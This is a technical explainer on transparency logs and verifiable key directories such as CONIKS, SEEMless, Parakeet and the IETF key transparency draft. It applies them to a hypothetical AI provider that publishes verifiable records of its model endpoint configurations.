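Suppose the provider had two valid proofs for `chat` against the same root, one for record B and one for record C. The last step of each proof hashes two children into the root. Nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash, so both proofs must contain the same two children. The path of `chat` starts with 0, so both proofs continue in the left child, where the same reasoning applies. The proofs therefore agree level by level until one reaches a leaf. The other must reach the same leaf, because the input for a leaf starts with `0x01` and the input for an inner node with `0x02`, so a match between the two would also require different inputs with the same hash. The leaf contains one commitment, which opens to only one record, so B and C must be the same.

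An inclusion proof and an absence proof for the same label also cannot both pass. At the point where the absence proof ends in a zero string or another label's leaf, the inclusion proof would need a different node with the same hash.

This argument does not assume that the provider built the tree honestly. If the provider puts the leaf for `chat` on the wrong branch, no valid proof for `chat` can lead to it. *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* (2023) calls this property strong soundness, meaning that nobody can produce contradictory proofs even for a root they chose themselves. The essay contrasts it with a simpler design that sorts the leaves and proves a value absent by showing the two leaves on either side of where it would be. In a tree over the numbers 2, 3, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 14, the adjacent leaves 7 and 9 prove that 8 is missing. But a dishonest server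 can keep 7 and 9 adjacent, put 8 elsewhere in the tree, and then prove 8 both present and absent.

If labels were sorted alphabetically, a provider could use the same trick to show one customer a record for `mini` and convince another that `mini` does not exist. Both customers would hold the same checkpoint, so comparing checkpoints would not expose the trick. According to the essay, sorted leaves are acceptable when several parties compute the root independently, as in a blockchain, but an AI provider computes its root alone.

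### The CONIKS directory

A prefix tree determines what one root can prove, but a working system must also link successive roots and decide who checks what. Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2015), in *CONIKS*, designed such a system for messaging users' public keys. Earlier proposals relied on outside monitors who read the whole log. Melara and colleagues thought that small providers would never attract such monitors and that many providers would not want to publish their lists of users, so they let each user's software check only that user's entry.

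A CONIKS provider publishes a new state of its directory at regular intervals, for example every hour. Each published state, and the interval up to the next, is an *epoch*. The directory is a prefix tree with these hashes:

```
inner = H(child0 || child1)
empty = H(k_empty || k_n || i || l)
leaf  = H(k_leaf  || k_n || i || l || commit(name || keys))
```

Here `i` is the path or the part of it that leads to the node, `l` is the depth, `k_empty` and `k_leaf` are constants that distinguish empty nodes from leaves, and `k_n` is a random number for the whole tree. Because each hash includes the node's location, an attacker searching for two inputs with the same hash must target one location rather than the whole tree at once. Empty nodes no longer share a default hash, but anyone can compute each one's hash from its location.

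Using a new `k_n` every epoch would extend this protection over time, but it would also change every hash in the tree, so clients could no longer reuse the proof parts they already have. For each customer of the invented provider, that would add about 10 kB of downloads a day per label, which the provider could well accept.

Each user's path, called a *private index*, is the hash of a verifiable unpredictable function (a simpler relative of the VRF) applied to the user name. Melara and colleagues later corrected a security error that they had copied from another paper's VRF scheme, so a builder should not take the construction from an early version. Private indices matter even if the provider never publishes a list of names, because every proof reveals something about the neighbouring branches, and without private indices an attacker could use this to test guessed names. CONIKS also lets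 a provider add dummy entries that look like real ones, so that outsiders learn only an upper limit on the number of users. An AI provider could hide the number of its private endpoints in the same way.

At each epoch, the provider signs a checkpoint, which Melara and colleagues call a signed tree root:

```
checkpoint_t = Sign(t || t_prev || root_t || H(checkpoint_prev) || P)
```

`t` and `t_prev` are the times of the current and previous epochs, and `P` lists the provider's policies, such as its VRF key and when it expects to publish next. Each checkpoint contains the hash of the previous one, so the checkpoints form a chain. If the provider shows two customers different checkpoints for the same epoch, their chains can never merge. The provider would have to maintain both chains forever, and each customer would have to stay on the one they were shown.

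A user who registers a key wants to use it immediately, without waiting for the next epoch. Melara and colleagues decided against epochs of a few seconds because they would create extra work for servers and clients. Instead, the provider signs a promise, called a *temporary binding*, which contains the current checkpoint, the user's index and the new key. If the next tree does not contain the key, the user has signed evidence that the provider broke its promise.

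An AI provider can avoid issuing most of these promises by publishing the record for a rollout one epoch before the first server switches. It would need a promise only for urgent changes, such as the immediate rollback of a faulty update.

### The four protocols, for keys and for endpoints

In the registration protocol, a user's client generates a key pair and sends the public key to the provider. If the name is free, the client receives a temporary binding and checks at the next epoch that the tree contains the key. For the `chat` endpoint, the provider writes the record itself, so outsiders can only check whether it has kept its promises.

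Private endpoints are closer to the original CONIKS design, where users can choose a strict policy that requires the old key to sign every new one. The invented provider could store Acme's public key in the first record for `acme-chat`, and clients would accept later records only if Acme had signed them. As in CONIKS, if Acme lost its signing key, it could not approve any more changes.

The *lookup* protocol works like the hand calculation above, but with longer paths. The provider returns the key, the proof that the index belongs to the name, the siblings and the current checkpoint. The client recomputes the root, and if the checkpoint is newer than the last one it checked, it also runs the auditing protocol. If the name has no entry, the provider returns an absence proof. A customer's software can look up `chat` once per epoch and keep the result, since later lookups in that epoch would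 return the same record.

*Monitoring* means that a client looks up its own user's name at every epoch and raises an alarm if the key has changed unexpectedly. Bob's client does not monitor Alice's key because Bob cannot tell whether a change was legitimate, so he relies on Alice's client to notice a false one. Customers of `chat` cannot tell whether a change to its record was legitimate either, and the endpoint has no counterpart to Alice's client to notice a false one for them. They can still use monitoring to learn that the record changed and at which epoch. This may be all an evaluator needs, since a safety test of configuration C no longer applies once the record names D.

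*Auditing* checks that everybody sees the same chain of checkpoints. Each CONIKS provider sends its newest checkpoint to the other providers at the start of every epoch. Each recipient checks the signature and compares the hash inside with the previous checkpoint it stored. A client then picks one or more of these auditors at random, asks which checkpoint they saw, and compares it with its own. The auditors never look at the entries, so they would accept any change to the record of `chat` as long as the chain is intact.

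Melara and colleagues calculate how likely clients are to catch a provider that shows Alice one checkpoint and Bob another. The provider's best strategy is to give each version to half of the auditors. If Alice and Bob each ask k auditors, the probability that both miss the deception is at most (1/4)ᵏ, so if they ask five each, they catch it 99.9% of the time. If a share p of the auditors colludes with the provider, the probability that both miss it becomes ((1 + p)/2)²ᵏ. Asking five auditors each, they then catch the deception 99.7% of the time when a tenth of the auditors collude, and about 94% of the time when half do.

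These odds assume that the provider cannot predict whom a client will ask. Melara and colleagues also expected many messaging providers, with different business models and under different laws, to audit each other. Fewer AI companies could do this, so the invented provider would probably have to recruit auditors from outside the industry.

### What the checks cost

Melara and colleagues calculated the downloads for a directory of 2³² users (about 4.3 billion), assuming hourly epochs, 1% of users adding or changing a key each day, and 128-bit security with elliptic-curve signatures. About 2²¹ entries would then change in each epoch.

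A lookup takes 33 hashes of 32 bytes, a 96-byte proof for the index and a 64-byte signature, or 1,216 bytes. Monitoring takes less per epoch, because the provider sends only those hashes on the user's path that have changed. After n changes at random places, about log₂ n hashes differ, so each epoch costs 64 + 21 × 32 = 736 bytes. An auditor needs only a signature, a root and a timestamp for each epoch, which add up to 104 bytes. Applying the same formulas to the invented provider, with 5,000 labels and about eight changes an hour, gives the last column:

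| Download | CONIKS, 2³² users | Invented provider |
|---|---|---|
| One lookup, without the record | 1,216 bytes | about 590 bytes |
| Monitoring one label for one epoch | 736 bytes | about 160 bytes |
| Monitoring one label for a day | 17.6 or 19.1 kB | about 3.9 kB |
| Auditing the provider for a day | 2.5 kB | 2.5 kB |

*CONIKS* gives two figures for a day's monitoring, 19.1 kB in its text and 17.6 kB in a table. Both are below the 20 kB its abstract claims, but that claim fails with RSA signatures, for which the same table gives 22.6 kB. Clients would download less if changes came in bursts, since spreading them evenly over the day is the worst case.

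Melara and colleagues timed a prototype. Adding 1,000 entries to a directory of 10 million users took an average of 2.6 seconds on a server with a 2.4 GHz processor. They describe this batch as about three times the load of one epoch, but if 1% of the users changed their keys each day, about 4,200 changes would arrive every hour. At the same rate, processing those changes would take about 11 seconds. On a laptop, checking a proof took 159 microseconds and checking the signature took about 400. The prototype did not yet support key changes, which an endpoint directory would need most.

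### A check for every epoch

A verified lookup proves that the record for `chat` was C in the tree of one epoch. It doesn't prove what the record was in earlier or later epochs. Suppose an evaluator tests `chat` from Monday to Friday, looks it up on Monday and Friday, and finds C both times. The provider could have recorded D on Wednesday and gone back to C on Thursday. The chain of checkpoints would be intact because it commits to Wednesday's root, but nobody can read the record for `chat` from the root alone.

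Laurie and Kasper described such a reversal, now called an oscillation attack, for certificates. An operator could mark a revoked certificate as valid, show that state to one victim and then change it back. They proposed recording every root in an append-only log, so that the brief state becomes public. McMillion and Linker's draft also logs each root, with a timestamp, and *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency systems, describes several designs that combine the two kinds of tree. With a Merkle log of roots, a customer who has been away can check with one short proof that no root has been removed, whereas the CONIKS chain requires every checkpoint in between. In both designs, someone still has to look up `chat` in Wednesday's tree to discover D.

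CONIKS clients therefore catch up by checking every epoch they missed. A customer of the invented provider who returns after 30 days has to check 720 epochs, which takes about 117 kB of data. The provider also has to keep every old tree available. Stanford's lecture slides *Key Transparency* list both requirements among the limits of CONIKS, along with the conflict between updating quickly and keeping the checking work small. If the provider published every minute so that changes appeared sooner, the signatures alone would take 92 kB a day, and a customer returning after 30 days would have to check 43,200 epochs.

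A single customer can handle these downloads, but monitoring also requires storing the results of earlier checks. Melara and colleagues assume that at least one of a user's devices has a reasonably accurate clock and secure storage for those results. Many programs that call an AI model start afresh for each job and keep no data from earlier ones, so the customer would have to run a separate service that follows `chat` and keeps the history.

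Checking every epoch is still necessary even though the record contains a version number. CONIKS has no rule against version numbers decreasing, so finding version 3 on both Monday and Friday does not rule out a change in between. Later designs, beginning with SEEMless, avoid the check for every epoch by building the version number into the tree.

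## Proving that a configuration is the newest version

A CONIKS directory has one entry per label, and each new record replaces the last. A provider can instead give every version its own entry by joining a version number to the label before applying the VRF. The first record for `chat` is then stored under `chat | 1` and the next under `chat | 2`, and both stay in the directory. If C is version 3, it is the newest configuration when the directory has an entry for version 3 and none for version 4.

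This helps the evaluator who looks up `chat` only on Monday and Friday. If the provider switches to D and back to C between those lookups, it creates versions 4 and 5. On Friday the evaluator receives C as version 5 and knows that the configuration changed during the test. The provider could hide the change only by deleting versions 4 and 5, so a versioned directory needs a rule about deletion and someone to enforce it.

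Versioned labels also protect private endpoints. Chase, Deshpande and Ghosh point out in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Key Directories* (the first version of the design known since 2019 as SEEMless) that CONIKS and two systems built on it may let an outsider trace when a particular user changes keys. If each version has its own VRF output, a former Acme employee who saved the position of version 3 of `acme-chat` can learn at most that the provider has replaced version 3, because the position of version 4 looks unrelated.

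Suppose that `chat` at the invented provider has by now had seven versions:

| Version | Record |
|---|---|
| 1 | A |
| 2 | B |
| 3 | C |
| 4 | C for 95% of requests, D for 5% |
| 5 | C and D for half each |
| 6 | D |
| 7 | D with a new safety filter |

### How a skipped number defeats the simple check

An inclusion proof for version n and an absence proof for n + 1 together prove that n is the newest version, as long as the provider never skips a number. Suppose it records configurations A, B and C as versions 1 to 3 and then D as version 5. It can give one customer C, with proofs that version 3 exists and version 4 does not, and another customer D, with proofs that version 5 exists and version 6 does not. Both sets of proofs lead to the same root, so the customers would not discover the problem by comparing checkpoints. An auditor who sees only VRF outputs cannot spot the gap either, because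 the outputs for `chat | 3` and `chat | 5` look like unrelated random strings.

Customers could rule this out by demanding a proof for every number from 1 up to the first missing one. D would then never pass, because version 4 is missing. But each lookup for an endpoint with 1,000 versions would need 1,001 proofs. SEEMless and the IETF protocol both need far fewer, and they divide the work between customers and monitors differently.

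### The SEEMless lookup

In Chase and colleagues' design, the provider keeps two sets of entries, each with its own tree. The full set contains every version of every label. The old set contains only the versions that a newer one has replaced. When the provider records version 7 of `chat`, it adds `chat | 7` to the full set and `chat | 6` to the old set. It never removes entries from either set.

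A customer who looks up `chat` receives version 7 with three proofs:

1. `chat | 7` is in the full set, with this record.
2. `chat | 7` is not in the old set.
3. The *marker* for version 7 is in the full set.

The marker is the entry for the largest power of two that does not exceed the version number, so the marker for version 7 is version 4. The documentation for `akd`, Meta's open-source Rust library, lists the same three conditions: the version must be in the tree, must not be stale, and must not be too far ahead of the latest marker. The library's checking code computes the marker's number as a power of two. Both the documentation and the code are on Docs.rs.

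None of the three proofs shows whether version 8 exists. If the provider adds version 7 but doesn't put `chat | 6` in the old set, it can prove to one customer that version 6 is current and to another that version 7 is. Neither customer can detect this from the lookup alone, so both depend on someone having checked the history of `chat`.

### The history proof and the role of markers

In messaging, Alice's phone asks for the history of her own name. For each version i, the provider proves that `i` was missing from the full set in the epoch before the change and present in the epoch of the change, which establishes when the change happened. It also proves that version i − 1 was in the old set from that epoch on, so no later lookup can have returned version i − 1 as current.

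The provider must also show that it has never given anyone a version above 7. A label gets at most one new version per epoch, so after 9,000 hourly epochs, a little over a year, a forged version could have any number up to 9,000. Alice's phone would need 8,993 absence proofs without markers, but with them it needs 11, for versions 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 8,192. For example, a customer accepts a forged version 5,000 only with a proof that version 4,096 exists, and Alice's phone has just verified that it does not.

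If the newest version were 5, a forged version 6 or 7 could use the genuine marker at 4. The history proof therefore also covers the version numbers between the newest version and the next power of two. These are always fewer than the genuine versions, because the next power of two is at most twice the newest version number. The number of markers that must be proven absent grows only with the logarithm of the number of epochs. Markers at every tenth version would leave shorter gaps to check but require hundreds of absence proofs for the markers.

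Alice's phone can run these last checks against only the newest root. The provider never removes entries, so a version missing today was also missing on every earlier day.

For a public endpoint, the provider can send the history to anyone who asks. A research group can use it to confirm that versions 1 to 6 of `chat` are in the old set and that no version above 7 exists. This rules out two "newest" versions, though the group still cannot recognise a false record.

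All this assumes that the sets only grow. The provider publishes a proof of this with every epoch, and Chase and colleagues require at least one honest auditor to check each proof. They designed the proofs to reveal little more than how many labels changed, so anyone can be an auditor. Another append-only structure stores the two roots from every epoch.

### Parakeet: less storage and a vote on each root

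Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2023) set out in *Parakeet* to make SEEMless work for billions of users. SEEMless stores enough data to rebuild its trees as they stood at any past epoch, and its implementation keeps everything in memory. They estimate that a service of WhatsApp's size, with about 10 million new or changed keys a day, would have to store some 27 TB within the first year.

Parakeet's trees also record when each entry was added. Storage then grows with the number of updates, whereas in SEEMless it also grows with the number of epochs, even those without updates. Malvai and colleagues report a saving of up to a factor of ten compared with existing solutions. The history proof is also simpler, because the provider can use the current tree to show when version 4 was added, without going back to the trees from just before and after the change.

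The invented provider has little need of this storage saving. Dividing the 27 TB by a year of updates at WhatsApp's scale gives at most about 7 kB per update, so the provider's 73,000 changes a year would need about half a gigabyte even in SEEMless. The stronger reason to read *Parakeet* is how it handles deletion and agreement on roots.

In deletion, which Malvai and colleagues call *compaction*, the provider first marks obsolete entries for removal and deletes them later, so an owner has time to notice if an entry that should stay has been marked. Malvai and colleagues describe this as a middle way between CONIKS, whose users must be online all the time, and SEEMless, which can never delete anything. The order of deletion matters in any design with an old set. If the provider deleted `chat | 3` from the old set but left it in the full set, C would again pass as current. An AI provider has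 less reason than a messaging company to delete old versions, since an evaluator may want to know a year later what `chat` was running during a test.

SEEMless assumes that everyone sees the same root at each epoch. Parakeet relies on a group of witnesses for this agreement, and they also do the work of an auditor. At each epoch, the provider sends them the new root with a proof that it has updated the directory correctly, and each witness checks the proof before signing the root. With 3f + 1 witnesses, of whom at most f are dishonest or broken, a root needs 2f + 1 signatures, which together form a *certificate*.

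With four witnesses, at most one may be dishonest, and a certificate needs three signatures. Certificates for two different roots in the same epoch would need six signatures, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both roots. An honest witness signs only one root per epoch, so the two certificates cannot both exist unless at least two witnesses are dishonest, which exceeds the limit.

Malvai and colleagues show that a directory can work without the consensus protocol or blockchain that earlier work had assumed it needs, because only the provider proposes roots. If the provider sends conflicting roots to different witnesses, it may get no certificate for that epoch. It then cannot publish, but this does not compromise safety. They guarantee that an honest provider will eventually get its certificate, but their model sets no limit on how long messages may take, so a certificate alone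 does not show that the root is recent.

### A log of prefix trees

The IETF protocol needs only one prefix tree for lookups, plus a Merkle log of timestamped roots. One log entry can cover any number of changes, so the hypothetical provider could publish hourly, with about eight changes in each entry.

The protocol numbers versions from 0, so the seven versions of `chat` become versions 0 to 6. To prove that 6 is the greatest, the provider sends what McMillion and Linker call a *binary ladder*. This is a fixed series of lookups in one prefix tree. It first tries the powers of two minus one (0, 1, 3, 7 and so on) until one is missing, then searches between the last number present and the one missing:

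```
0   present
1   present
3   present
7   absent     the greatest version is between 3 and 6
5   present    it is 5 or 6
6   present    it is 6
```

The provider states that the greatest version is 6 and sends all the proofs at once, so the customer does not have to send six requests. The customer works out which lookups the ladder must contain and what result each should give.

Versions 2 and 4 are not in this ladder, and McMillion and Linker do not require every lower version to exist. Even with gaps, a provider cannot prove two different newest versions from the same tree. Each lookup in a ladder depends only on earlier results, so two ladders that end at different versions make the same lookups until one lookup gives "present" in one ladder and "absent" in the other. For example, a provider that claimed version 5 was the greatest would have to prove version 6 absent, but the same tree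 shows it present.

The provider that skipped a version number would fail too. In the IETF numbering, A, B and C are versions 0 to 2, and D is version 4. A ladder for D requires version 3, which does not exist, so C is the only version the provider can prove to be the greatest. The provider cannot update `chat` until it fills the gap.

The number of lookups in the ladder grows slowly with the number of versions. An average endpoint of the invented provider has about 15 versions after a year and needs eight lookups, while one with 1,000 versions needs 20. A SEEMless customer relies on a monitor to check the old set, but here the customer has confirmed which version is newest without one, though only for this tree.

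### Searching across the log

Each prefix tree covers only one moment. The tree isn't append-only, and draft 06 describes how to remove entries, so a provider could remove version 6 and then prove from the newest tree that version 5 is the greatest version. Customers therefore also look at an earlier tree that monitors should already have checked.

To decide which earlier trees to check, everyone treats the log as a search tree with the same shape. Its root is the entry whose position is one less than the largest power of two that fits in the log, and the same rule applies to the entries on either side. With 9,000 hourly entries, the root is entry 8191. Going right repeatedly from there leads to entries 8703, 8959, 8991 and 8999, the newest entry. The root and these four entries form the *frontier*.

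Label owners have to check certain log entries, called *distinguished* entries. The operator sets a *Reasonable Monitoring Window*, say one day. An entry is distinguished if the entries that bound its part of the search tree are at least one window apart in time. If the log adds an entry every hour and the window is one day, every sixteenth entry is distinguished. A distinguished entry stays distinguished, so the provider cannot later exempt it from inspection.

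To find the newest version of `chat`, a customer starts at the last distinguished entry, 8991, and follows the frontier to 8999. For the tree at 8991, the provider sends the full ladder of six lookups. At 8999, it can leave out the five versions that the lookups at 8991 showed to be present and prove only that version 7 is still missing. If the provider removed version 6 between the two entries and claimed that version 5 was the newest, the customer would find version 6 in the tree at 8991 and reject the answer.

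Evaluators sometimes need an old version. Suppose that version 3 of `chat` entered the log at position 5,000 and version 4 at position 6,000. A search for version 3 begins at the root, entry 8191, where the greatest version is higher than 3, so it moves left to 4095. The greatest version there is 2, so it moves right to 6143. The greatest version there is 4, so it moves left to 5119, where the greatest version is 3, and the search ends after four entries. The evaluator now has a proof that version 3 was the newest at the time stamped on entry 5119. Operators may set a maximum lifetime after which they can discard old trees, and a search will fail if the version stopped being current longer ago than that.

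### Who has to keep watching

*Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), the companion document, defines the owner of a label as a user who either starts every change to it or must be told about every change. For each new version, the owner checks that the provider inserted it correctly and searches the tree as it stood just before the insertion. Without that search, the provider could insert a malicious value, replace it with a harmless one, and report only the harmless one. At every distinguished entry, the owner also uses a ladder to check that the newest version is the one they expect.

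Acme can be the owner of `acme-chat`. Only the provider starts changes to `chat`, but it could let a university group or an evaluator register as an owner that it notifies after each change. That owner could confirm that versions appear in order and that none disappears.

A customer who looks up a label has to check again later only if no distinguished entry yet contains the version they were shown. Suppose that version 6 of `chat` entered the log at position 8995 and a customer looks it up at 8999. No distinguished entry contains it yet, so the provider could show version 6 to this customer and remove it before any owner checks. The customer therefore stores the position and the version number. Sixteen hours later, entry 9007 has become distinguished, and the customer asks for proof that versions 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6 are present there. If version 6 has been removed, the provider cannot produce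 that proof.

McMillion describes three ways to deploy the protocol, and these follow-up checks are compulsory in only one of them.

In *Contact Monitoring*, owners and customers do the checking without an outside organisation. Their software must also look for split views, either by asking the provider for its checkpoint over an anonymous connection or by comparing checkpoints directly with other users.

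In *Third-Party Auditing*, the provider runs the log, and an outside auditor signs its checkpoints. For each log entry, the auditor receives the added and removed tree entries. It refuses to sign if the provider has removed something that never appeared in a distinguished entry, so a provider could not show version 6 for three hours and then erase it without the auditor's help. Because the auditor sees only VRF outputs and commitments, it does not know whether a removed entry was the newest version of a label or a long-obsolete one. The invented provider publishes the VRF outputs of its public labels, which would let an auditor tell the difference. Auditors usually work in the background and may lag behind the log by an amount the operator fixes in advance.

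In *Third-Party Management*, the outside manager stores and runs the log, and the provider signs each new version. If the provider's and manager's counters stop matching, the manager fills the gap with dummy versions whose commitments are all zeros. Customers are safe as long as the provider and the manager do not collude. In both third-party arrangements, several organisations can sign jointly, provided that at least a majority must take part.

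McMillion and Linker warn that users who keep no data between requests generally gain nothing over verifying a signature from the operator and, where there is one, the third party. For AI customers, this may matter more than the choice of arrangement. A program that starts afresh for each job can rely on an auditor's signature, or it can leave the lookups to a service in the customer's own network that stores past checkpoints and rejects any version number lower than the last one it received.

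That service could also save the programs a separate lookup. McMillion and Linker define a *credential*, a proof that users send directly to each other and that the recipient checks against distinguished entries it already knows. The AI provider could attach a credential to each answer from `chat`, containing a single ladder from a recent distinguished entry. The credential would not include changes recorded after that entry, so a customer who needs the latest record would still have to ask the log.

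### What the drafts leave open

McMillion and Linker posted draft 06 of the protocol on 2 November 2026, and it expires on 6 May 2027 unless a newer draft replaces it. The IETF's key transparency working group intends it to become a standard, but the steering group that approves standards has not begun its review. The companion document, now at draft 11, is intended only to be informational. Implementers can expect both documents to change.

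In the draft of April 2026, McMillion and Linker gave rules for adding entries to the prefix tree but not for removing them. Draft 06 has rules for both and adds the auditor's check on removals. Customers therefore cannot assume that a version number never goes down, because that depends on monitoring. Draft 06 puts the byte `0x02` before a leaf of the prefix tree and `0x03` before an inner node, to distinguish them from the log's nodes, which use `0x00` and `0x01`. Software that uses other bytes will compute different roots.

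The draft also defines no message for reporting that a label does not exist. The ladders contain absence proofs, but a client must reject a search result that reports a missing label unless its developers have adopted their own documented format. A customer would need such a format to get proof that the provider answers under an unrecorded name such as `vision`. Application developers must also decide how users compare checkpoints and how many past distinguished entries count as recent.

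### Seven versions in both designs

The estimates below are for a first lookup of `chat`, which has seven versions, against 9,000 hourly epochs. They assume about 73,000 versions in the tree and 80-byte VRF proofs, and exclude the record itself.

| Download | SEEMless | IETF draft 06 |
|---|---|---|
| Version that the provider claims is newest | 7 | 6 (counting from 0) |
| Lookups | 7 present, 4 present, 7 not old | 0, 1, 3, 5, 6 present, 7 absent; then 7 absent again |
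| Tree hashes | about 1.6 kB | about 3.3 kB |
| VRF proofs | 240 bytes | 480 bytes |
| Commitments, salt and signature | about 130 bytes | about 220 bytes |
| Log hashes and times | none | about 1.4 kB |
| Total | about 2 kB | about 5.3 kB |

A CONIKS lookup for this provider took about 590 bytes. A customer using the IETF design who returns after a day needs only about 240 bytes from the log, so the total falls to 4.2 kB. These differences hardly matter compared with the traffic of an ordinary model request. The IETF customer downloads the extra kilobytes once per lookup and no longer has to trust that somebody has checked the old set.

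The amount of data needed for monitoring differs much more. For the SEEMless history of `chat`, a monitor needs 31 proofs: 14 for the dates of the seven versions, six for the old set and 11 for the missing markers. With the VRF proofs and the evidence for past roots, the total is about 22 kB for the whole year. If the tree records when each entry arrived, as in Parakeet, seven of the 31 proofs are unnecessary and the total falls to about 15 kB. Checking every epoch in CONIKS would have taken about 1.5 MB over the same period.

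Under the IETF protocol, an owner downloads a new ladder for every distinguished entry, even if the label has not changed. With a one-day window, there are about 560 distinguished entries in 9,000 hours, and their ladders total about 1.2 MB, not much less than in CONIKS. The design saves a lot of data when a log has many more entries than the window has hours, or when the operator chooses a longer window. With a seven-day window, only every 128th hourly entry is distinguished, and the total falls to about 150 kB. But a customer who looks up a new version may then wait almost a week for the follow-up check to finish, and an owner could take as long to notice that a version has disappeared.

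## Building the map from a public log of changes

In CONIKS, SEEMless and the IETF protocol, the provider updates its directory and publishes the new root, and outsiders check the result. If the provider instead computes the map from a public log of every configuration change (a log-derived map), outsiders can also check how the provider got from one state to the next, which they cannot do from the map alone.

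### Why a map cannot prove its own history

A client of a log keeps the last checkpoint it accepted, which Transparency.dev calls a *golden checkpoint*, and replaces it only with one that passes a consistency proof. A provider that shows Acme a different log from the one it shows others therefore has to maintain that second log for as long as Acme is a customer, as with the chain of checkpoints in CONIKS. If the provider even once sent Acme a checkpoint from the wrong log, Acme would hold two signed checkpoints that contradict each other.

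With a plain map, the provider can give Acme a root with configuration B for one hour, then switch Acme to the root everyone else has, with configuration C. Acme's software accepts the new root because configurations are allowed to change, and the provider doesn't have to maintain a separate history for Acme.

Clients of a plain map, without a log of its changes, cannot efficiently detect split views. An operator can turn any map into any other, so it could show two people different maps and claim that both were valid at different times. The original edition of Google's *Verifiable Data Structures*, from November 2015, wrongly listed efficient detection of split views among the things these clients can do. Philip Potter questioned this on the binary-transparency mailing list in January 2016. Ben Laurie, one of the paper's authors, first replied that a log of all changes accompanies the map.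 Potter pointed out that the passage was about maps without a log, and Laurie conceded that clients of such a map can detect a split view only in the trivial sense that two different roots belong to different trees. Transparency.dev later stated that the original claim was wrong, and Google's 2021 edition lists "No" for this property in its table of log and map properties.

An operator can prove that a map has grown correctly if entries may be added but never changed, as in a directory that stores `chat | 7` beside `chat | 6`. Proving that M entries were added to a map of N labels takes O(M log N) hashes, or roughly one path through the tree for each new entry. For the invented provider's 200 changes a day in a tree of 73,000 versions, that is about 3,200 hashes, or 100 kB a day. A directory with a billion entries and ten million additions a day would need some 300 million hashes, or almost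 10 GB, a day. *Self-Auditable Key Transparency at Scale* (Hafezi, 2026) estimates that auditing WhatsApp's directory takes as much computation as hashing hundreds of megabytes every minute.

An AI provider's directory is small enough to avoid this problem, but the proof shows only that nothing disappeared. It doesn't show that a rollback restored the intended configuration or that a withdrawn endpoint stayed withdrawn. Outsiders can check either of these only if they can see the changes.

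### From the change log to a map checkpoint

The seven-entry log from the beginning shows how the parts connect:

```
 change log            map                map checkpoint log

 0  chat   runs A
 1  search runs P
 2  chat   runs B      chat    C  (v3)    entry 41:
 3  code   runs Q  ->  code    S  (v2) ->   map root  9c1e...
 4  search runs R      search  R  (v2)      log size  7
 5  chat   runs C                           log root  4f0a...
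 6  code   runs S
```

The provider appends each change to the change log and signs a checkpoint, which witnesses also sign. The map's operator downloads the entries, checks that they produce the root in the log checkpoint, and replays them in order. It then builds a prefix tree from the result and publishes a map checkpoint, which contains the map root and the log checkpoint it started from. It writes the map checkpoint to a second Merkle log, the *map checkpoint log*, whose checkpoints witnesses also sign. The second log prevents the operator from giving Acme a map that no one else sees, because Acme's software accepts only maps in that log, where auditors can see them.

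The two logs and the map can have different operators. In Google's example, a monitor builds a map from domain names to certificates using a certificate log run by somebody else. A university could build a map from the invented provider's change log and answer lookups itself. Customers would then have a second source for the same answer, and the university's map root should match the provider's whenever both maps are built from the same log checkpoint.

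To look up `chat`, a customer checks the signatures on the newest checkpoint of the map checkpoint log. One inclusion proof shows that the last entry in that log contains the map root, and a second shows that the record is in the map with that root. For the invented provider, with hourly maps, a lookup takes a little over a kilobyte of data in the first year, not counting the record and the witnesses' signatures.

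The change log can be updated much more often than the map. Valsorda's keyserver can issue checkpoints a second apart when entries arrive, and collecting the witnesses' signatures adds less than a second. A customer who needs a fresher answer than the hourly map gives can check the newest log entries. If the map covers 73,000 entries and the log now has 73,006, the customer downloads the six new entries, checks that they extend the old root to the new one, and looks for `chat` among them. At about eight changes an hour, the download is rarely more than ten or twenty kilobytes.

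### The mapping rule for the invented provider

In Google's 2015 example of a database built this way, a "set" entry stores a value and a "delete" entry stores an empty string. The lookup function returns "none" for an empty string, so a deleted label looks as if it had never existed. The rule below marks the endpoint as withdrawn instead. Every log entry contains a label with its VRF proof, a version number, a start time and an operation.

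```
newest = {}    # label -> the record now in force
past   = {}    # (label, version) -> the variants it listed

for position in 0 .. log_size - 1:
    e = parse(log[position])
    if e is malformed, or its label or VRF proof is invalid:
        continue

    last = newest[e.label].version if e.label in newest else 0
    if e.version != last + 1:
        continue

    if e.op == "set":
        state, variants = "active", e.variants
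    elif e.op == "rollback" and (e.label, e.to) in past:
        state, variants = "active", past[e.label, e.to]
    elif e.op == "withdraw":
        state, variants = "withdrawn", []
    else:
        continue

    newest[e.label] = record(e.label, e.version, e.starts,
                             state, variants)
    if state == "active":
        past[e.label, e.version] = variants

map_root = prefix_tree_root(newest)
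```

The map uses the highest version, but only if the version numbers have no gaps. If it always used the highest version, a change mistyped as version 700 would block the next 692 changes to `chat`.

`chat` had reached version 7, configuration D with a new safety filter. Suppose the filter refuses too many harmless requests, and the provider goes back to version 6, which was D without it. Later the provider withdraws the endpoint, then brings it back with a new configuration, E:

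| New log entry for `chat` | `chat` in the map after replay |
|---|---|
| Version 8, roll back to 6 | Version 8, D without the filter |
| Version 8, set E | No change, because version 8 exists already |
| Version 9, withdraw | Version 9, withdrawn |
| Version 10, set E | Version 10, E |

A rollback creates a new version with old content, so an evaluator who tested version 6 can see that the tested configuration is back. If the provider instead logged version 6 a second time, the rule would skip the entry.

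The second row shows two deployment tools each writing a version 8 at the same moment. The log contains both entries, but only the earlier one counts, so each tool has to check that its change has taken effect in the map before it restarts any server. Otherwise, the servers could run E while every customer gets a valid proof for D.

A rollback entry also reveals that the old system prompt has returned, which fresh salts would otherwise hide. A provider that wants to keep this secret can instead write an ordinary "set" entry with new salts. Private endpoints use only "set" entries. Each one contains a VRF output, a version number and a commitment to the hidden record, and any withdrawal is recorded inside that hidden record.

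Everyone who runs the rule must get the same result, byte for byte, so the rule cannot read a clock or draw random numbers. If the operator salted each leaf while building the map, every replay would produce a different root, so in this design public leaves hold a plain hash of the record and private leaves hold the commitment already in the log. Parsers can also produce different results. If an entry contains the field `version` twice, one JSON library may take the first value and another the last, so the rule must explicitly reject such entries.

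### Who replays the log, and how often

An outside auditor has to rebuild the map for every map checkpoint and compare the roots, because the eleven o'clock map could break the rule even if the noon map follows it. According to Transparency.dev, the work of verification grows linearly with the number of map revisions, so operators have to publish revisions slowly enough for every verifier to keep up. If a root is wrong, the auditor has good evidence, since the signed map checkpoint identifies the log checkpoint and anyone can repeat the calculation.

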